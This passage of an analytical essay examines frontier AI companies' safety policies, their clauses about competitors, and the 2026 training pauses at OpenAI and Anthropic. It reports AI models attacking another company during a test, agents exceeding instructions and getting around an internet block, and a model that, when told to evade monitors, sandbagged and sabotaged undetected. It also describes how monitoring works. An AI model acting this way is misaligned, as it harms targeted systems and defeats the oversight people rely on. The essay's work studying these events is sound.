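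The schedule pressure is well documented only for K-19, and even there accounts differ about the emergency cooling. Reactor accidents continued until 1989, decades after the Soviet Union had acquired a large nuclear fleet, so an early rush to catch up can't explain all of them. Habits from that period may have lasted, but training and supervision were probably more important in the later accidents.

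### What the submarines suggest about AI

Comparing the two navies shows that intense military competition is compatible with strict safety rules, at least for a country that is ahead and has one organisation with authority over the whole technology. It can't show how safe their reactors would have been without the arms race, because both navies were in it. To copy Rickover's system for AI, a government would need similar power over design, training and inspection, but competing private companies do most of the AI work.

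The US Navy also had selfish reasons to be careful. A submarine with a damaged reactor is useless in a war, and a reactor accident endangers the submarine's own crew most. Ølgaard estimates that even the worst kind of accident, which happens during refuelling, mainly affects an area within about 10 kilometres. Each country could therefore protect itself without an agreement with its rival, but it could not do so against an AI catastrophe that spread worldwide.

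Reactor engineers also knew what they needed to prevent, and could measure temperature, pressure and radiation. AI developers have less reliable measurements, especially if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. If a company has recorded few failures, its models could be safe, or it could have failed to find their faults so far.

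## AI companies' safety policies and their clauses about competitors

No single office controls the design of AI models the way Rickover's headquarters controlled the design of American naval reactors. Most of the limits on the strongest models come from the frontier safety policies of the companies that build them. These policies set out which safeguards a company's most capable models need before it trains them further or releases them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI.

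The policies count as planned control because the competing companies wrote them themselves, before any catastrophe. They are also unusually direct evidence about competition, because the three best-known companies have each described in writing how their rivals' behaviour could change their own safeguards.

### If-then promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of conditional promises. The company named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as seriously helping someone build a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards it would need. If a model was going to reach one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

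Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards models several generations away would need.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, a process it calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar policies within months, so competition for staff and reputation can evidently lead companies to make plans.

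The policy first required costly new safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company added software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and made the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. Anthropic applied the safeguards although it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold, and it found the cost reasonable. The safeguards did put it at a commercial disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

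In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees who could do this added little to the dangers ASL-3 addressed. That may be right, but no outsider could have blocked the change. Anthropic had reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found a few small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

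### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

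In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist before the results are ready. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people.

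Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has defined a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable state hackers, and considers meeting it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The new policy therefore has two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other contains what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. The main changes were:

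| Safeguard | Before the rewrite | Since the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Unconditional in practice | Unconditional |
| Security against theft by governments (roughly RAND's SL4) | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | A commitment | No longer a commitment; a similar recommendation applies at a higher threshold |
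| A pause if safeguards are not ready | A commitment, with an exception in a footnote | A commitment only in certain competitive situations |
| A public report on overall risk every three to six months | None | A commitment |
| A public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | A commitment to publish it, but not to meet the goals |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It attached conditions to the ones it had not yet built, which would have cost far more. The race models would predict roughly this pattern.

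### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the promises that depend on competitors. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

Two of the three promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If effective computing power would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). The July revision also excluded the case where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays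 constant or slows, because the threshold is meant to identify self-reinforcing progress.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

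Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, as far as it can judge them, and to delay its own models until it does. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. If even one competitor at that level cannot make this argument, the promise no longer applies.

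The last promise, which Anthropic calls general upleveling, applies to models of any capability. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund like this commitment because it supports a race to the top. The commitment could spread cheap safeguards, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to copy one that would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor.

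Anthropic's promise about its lead closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken as its lead shrinks, and none once the lead is gone. Anthropic's version is cruder because it requires a full delay while the lead is "significant" and nothing afterwards. The company doesn't define how many months would count as significant.

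Together, Anthropic's promises about the lead and about careful competitors look like the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. That pacing works only if the follower slows down once it has caught up. If a competitor catches up and keeps racing, neither promise requires Anthropic to delay. The models predict the most danger in this situation, and Anthropic wrote the new policy with it in mind.

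The standard of proof also favours continuing over delaying. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, so it has no obligation when it doesn't know where its rivals stand, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. A promise like Anthropic's would not have required Arthur Compton to delay in 1942, when he had no intelligence about the German bomb project and assumed that it might be ahead.

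### Decisions that rest on rivals' risks

A company can defend a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same dangers. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Its policy allows the argument but makes it harder to use quietly.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

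In these cases, Anthropic's report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy commits Anthropic to admitting when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total risk.

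This is a real check, since people who don't run the company day to day have to agree to the argument and put their names to it, but it's much weaker than the FDA's power over vaccines. Both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, and they may find the "everyone else is doing it" argument as persuasive as the managers do. The rule also applies only when Anthropic itself decides that industry-wide risk is high. Williams and Freund describe how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The extra approval creates a similar but milder incentive to conclude that the risk is low.

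### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for hacking if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave this rating in September 2026, to its model Astra.

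The April 2025 version also introduced a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

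Under its provision, OpenAI may loosen its strict requirements if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic currently promises to tighten its more modest ones if it has a lead or its rivals are careful. OpenAI's trigger is easier to check, because everyone can see a release but few people outside a laboratory can see a lead. However, each company could lower its safety standards to just above a careless rival's while adding little risk of its own. If several companies did this in turn, they would cut safety in small steps, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest real competitors might.

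These rules may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, although its September announcement about Astra still referred readers to the 2025 update. Who applies the rules is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts.

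Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, that trigger stronger security and stricter review before release. In the February 2025 version, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind noted that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

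Anthropic was therefore the last of the three to make its dependence on competitors prominent. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since made the same argument, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and so has proposed that companies agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards work before going further.

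### The dispute over the dropped pause

Critics of Anthropic's rewrite think it dropped a promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats this as a matter of trust, since the abandoned commitments included one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar complaint in October 2026. He also objected to the separate, weaker document that Anthropic uses to comply with AI laws, which he says puts no binding limits on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists all of Calvin's criticisms.

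The timing supports the critics. Under the old policy, once AI could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it released a new policy without the threshold. However, Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of later models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

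Another reason Williams and Freund worry about losing the pause is that governments would have had to take notice if a leading company had stopped because its own models were too dangerous. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and carries on anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's as an excuse, without adopting its new reports.

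Anthropic's defenders reply that it never made an unconditional promise. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for this. A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier article about such policies, which included a plan to delay AI "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same article did warn, however,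 that irresponsible companies might rush ahead of those that kept their promises.

Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year and believes some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, came to a similar view. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the old policy, and that it was better to say so than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. Using the exception instead would have given the company an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

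Anthropic's central argument, that a lone pause would make the world less safe, is harder to accept in full. In Gan's model, one of three companies can still reduce the risk noticeably by slowing down alone. The benefit would probably be smaller if that company was the most careful of the three, and Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the company that would take its place in the lead. Anthropic may be right about this, but every company in a race can believe the same about itself. Williams and Freund add that a company convinced it faces a collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

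Anthropic still chose to be careful after dropping the promise. In April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, after strengthening its safeguards against hacking. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

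A voluntary pause can protect the public as well as a promised one while it lasts, but competitors can't count on it in advance. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious firm leads others to slow down because it can convincingly commit to caution. Anthropic gave up some of that ability when it rewrote the policy, and a company that has changed one promise will find it harder to convince rivals that it will keep another.

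### Whether the new reports add accountability

Anthropic says that publishing its reasoning in the Risk Reports and the Roadmap makes up for some of what the policy lost. It has met at least one Roadmap goal early. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system for attacking its own biological safeguards had matched the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in them, nearly three months before the target date (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). However, Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

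Outside review of the Risk Reports is a better test. The policy requires a review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, still leaned towards thinking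 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

Outsiders would probably never have learned of this disagreement under the old policy. But competition also limits what the new reports reveal. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. As a result, the public can't check much of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

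On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". A safety document from the previous day had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if Anthropic decides that one of its models is highly capable, the policy requires a delay only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every close competitor has its risks under control.

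## The training slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's current safety policy allows the company to pause but seldom requires it to, and OpenAI's requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. Even so, both companies held back some of their most advanced work between April and November 2026, while competing for the same customers, staff and investors. OpenAI first paused training after its models attacked another company. By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying its next model, although no incident had forced it to.

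### Limited releases and a petition

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find software flaws on its own. It instead offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The news site Claw Times reports that OpenAI announced a cybersecurity product for selected partners in the same week. OpenAI had probably settled on this approach before Anthropic's decision, rather than following its example, because the product grew out of a pilot for vetted organisations that began in February.

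A limited release is a milder form of control than a pause in training, because it gives up sales without slowing work on the next model. In June, Anthropic made a safer version generally available, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that an Anthropic blog post that month called for a global pause in AI development.

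In July, employees of AI companies launched a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Pacing means deliberately slowing the training or release of the most capable models so that safeguards can catch up. All the frontier companies had signed the petition by 19 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The petition couldn't force the companies to delay anything, but it came from people they compete to hire. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that led up to OpenAI's more cautious tone in September. Competition for staff probably pushed the companies towards caution, whatever effect competition for customers had.

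### OpenAI slows its training

In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A few weeks later, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have Critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it reached this conclusion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

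On 18 August, OpenAI described broader measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the results that score well.) It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

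The company also expanded its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

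OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) as the work being monitored. The figure varies a lot between jobs and excludes work that OpenAI leaves unmonitored, so it does not mean that OpenAI uses a fifth of all its computing power for safety.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing once a model became Critical. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and the Associated Press dates it to July, so it probably began before anyone at OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. The framework's plan therefore explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August much better than it explains the first pause.

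Anthropic did not match the pause. It told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic was using a rival's restraint to advertise itself, which is one way competition can harm a company that admits to a problem. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

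### The release of Astra

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and began monitoring all public use in which the model operates software tools. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay this version, though OpenAI did delay other parts of Astra's development and release.

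There is a good case that planned control worked here. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came close to the Critical level. When one did, the company restricted its own work within a day and accepted weeks of disruption without any assurance that rivals would do the same.

The extra time also seems to have produced better safeguards. OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems when they were supposed to be working on a hard task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated its original environment, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

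One argument against treating the slowdowns as planned control is that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the relevant training only after its models had attacked a real company. Another is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards met its own standard.

A more technical worry comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model. The new monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that it breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

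These findings make the good test results somewhat less reassuring. A model that hides bad behaviour well can score the same as one that behaves well, and OpenAI was releasing a model that was harder to monitor than the last. Still, the written threshold changed what the company did. OpenAI kept to it when that meant weeks of delay, but nobody knows whether it would have done so if the delay had been a year.

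### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

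Amodei thinks the well-known calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models would make the extra time useful. This is a fair point about research, but waiting also gave companies more money to lose from a pause, which he does not discuss at that point in the essay. The biologists who halted some of their DNA experiments in 1974 did so before their field had an industry, whereas by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing the largest stock-market listing on record.

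He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
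- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. It did not promise that weekend to train its models more slowly.

The second step runs into Amodei's central constraint. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. A simple sum shows how tight this is:

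longest delay = lead over China + any slowdown in China

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lead therefore covers the time he wants only if it is a full 12 months and one extra year is enough. Otherwise the plan depends on slowing China too, by agreement or through export controls on chips, which he also supports.

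Using up the whole lead could also tempt a very hostile rival to deploy unsafe technology early, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Critics attacked the constraint from both sides. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that the United States shouldn't slow down. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the Americans could have caught up by building more of them, but better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind might never recover. This is a strong argument against losing the lead, but Amodei also wants to keep the lead and would give up only part of it.

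The main difference between them is over how well anyone can measure the lead. In 1942 American scientists thought they might be behind Germany when they were far ahead, and a few years later American officials overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union. If Washington believed it was a year ahead of China but was only six months ahead, a nine-month delay would put China in front. Thiessen's argument is a better reason to leave a wide margin for error than to proceed at full speed.

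In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody should assume the United States would still control it. If he is right, democracies could reasonably slow down by more than their lead, because falling behind would be less disastrous than Amodei thinks.

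### Agreement in principle

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that three rivals had publicly agreed by the same evening: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry's chips and could lose sales in a slowdown, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

Altman had already been moving in this direction. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift would have a downside, but thought it was justified to keep up confidence in American companies.

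These endorsements required very little of the executives. Each supported slowing down together, but none announced a limit on his own company's training that day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's best choice depends on its rival's when danger is in the middle range. Executives in that situation would all sincerely praise a joint slowdown, and could still all keep racing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. No law prevented any of them from training more slowly on its own. The government was unlikely to force them to, since Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

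The companies could answer that a firm that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, while firms that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to limit output. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* mentions this antitrust risk, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. But competition law is a better excuse for not signing a pact than for doing nothing, as the next two slowdowns showed.

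### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September. On 25 September it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. News of the pause came hours later, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

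The pause evidently began several days before the public heard of it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, so it had stopped on about 20 September. It also gives another cause, that experimental models had got around a block on internet access. In August, OpenAI had described new controls to keep its riskier work off the internet. If the models got past the block in September, those controls would look less adequate than the company believed.

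On the other hand, OpenAI stopped training a second time within three months, while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic. If its first pause had been only for publicity, it would have had little reason to pause again so soon. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's announcement that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access, on 23 October, about three weeks after the event.

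### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. He said the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights. He described the delay as a choice rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

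Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had already paused the general release of new advanced models that month.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the most unusual measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. The wait matters more as AI speeds up research. If each model would otherwise start improving its successor after 90 days, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 16 per cent. If AI cut the cycle to 14 days, the wait would double it. However fast research became, the wait would limit any chain of models improving models to about 26 steps a year. Older models could keep working in the meantime, so the wait limits only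 one source of acceleration.

Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit of this kind, along with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a rule against training or deploying models whose safeguards have not kept up.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether it might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic let them see its earlier training schedule and publish what they found.

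OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI proposed common safety standards for companies, because holding back alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. But Altman and Brockman also defend competition, partly because it helps to prevent a concentration of power. This concern makes pacing difficult, because an agreement strong enough to slow the leading companies might also protect them from newcomers.

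### Pauses that rivals hear about late

A slowdown can influence rivals only if they know about it. But the companies told the public about most of their slowdowns when these were under way or already over:

| Slowdown | When it happened | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks, apparently starting in July | 18 August, after it had ended |
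| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| OpenAI's second pause | About 20 September to 1 October | About 25 September; the end on 23 October |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | November to January | 30 November |

Another laboratory could hardly have slowed down in response to OpenAI's first pause, because the pause was over by the time OpenAI confirmed it. Rivals may have heard rumours, though, and OpenAI staff told a conference in early August that the company was slowing its testing.

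A company that announces a pause in advance tells its rivals when to hurry, so there is an obvious commercial reason for the silence. The hold on the largest run and Anthropic's delay are more useful as signals because competitors learned of both while they could still respond. Neither had a binding end date or a way for a rival to check it.

### What the slowdowns cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its customers don't seem to have left. By 11 September, eight days after releasing Astra, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many people were using the model. With computing power that scarce, monitoring cost OpenAI revenue, because the same chips could have served paying customers.

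Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months he gives for the lead over China. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the old pace. But the company delayed only one stage of one model and could keep improving its existing models, so the loss is probably smaller.

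Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence because other news could have moved the price, especially less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. Still, the rise counts somewhat against the idea that investors automatically punish a company for slowing down.

There is also no clear evidence that a rival gained. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back its Mythos models until June, but in September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, still described it as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. OpenAI had paused that summer and was behind, but there is no evidence that the pause was the reason. Rivals had known about the pretraining delay for only a few days by early December.

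Some of the year's other delays are not evidence of restraint. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh, and then restricted OpenAI's as well. OpenAI froze new Pro subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Counting every late model or subscription freeze in 2026 as pacing would greatly overstate how much the companies chose to give up.

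### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit. Critics of Anthropic have long suspected it of wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, and Amodei acknowledges the accusation in his September essay.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to who would set the pace. In September Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares and reportedly advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. Amodei presents this as a benefit, since coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

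The theory explains some of the events poorly. Companies behind Anthropic also endorsed the plan, although an equal slowdown would have kept them behind. A company that cared only about handicapping others would have little reason to delay its own training six weeks before any law required it. It would also be odd to invite in embedded evaluators just for appearances, since METR had already publicly disagreed with one of Anthropic's risk reports.

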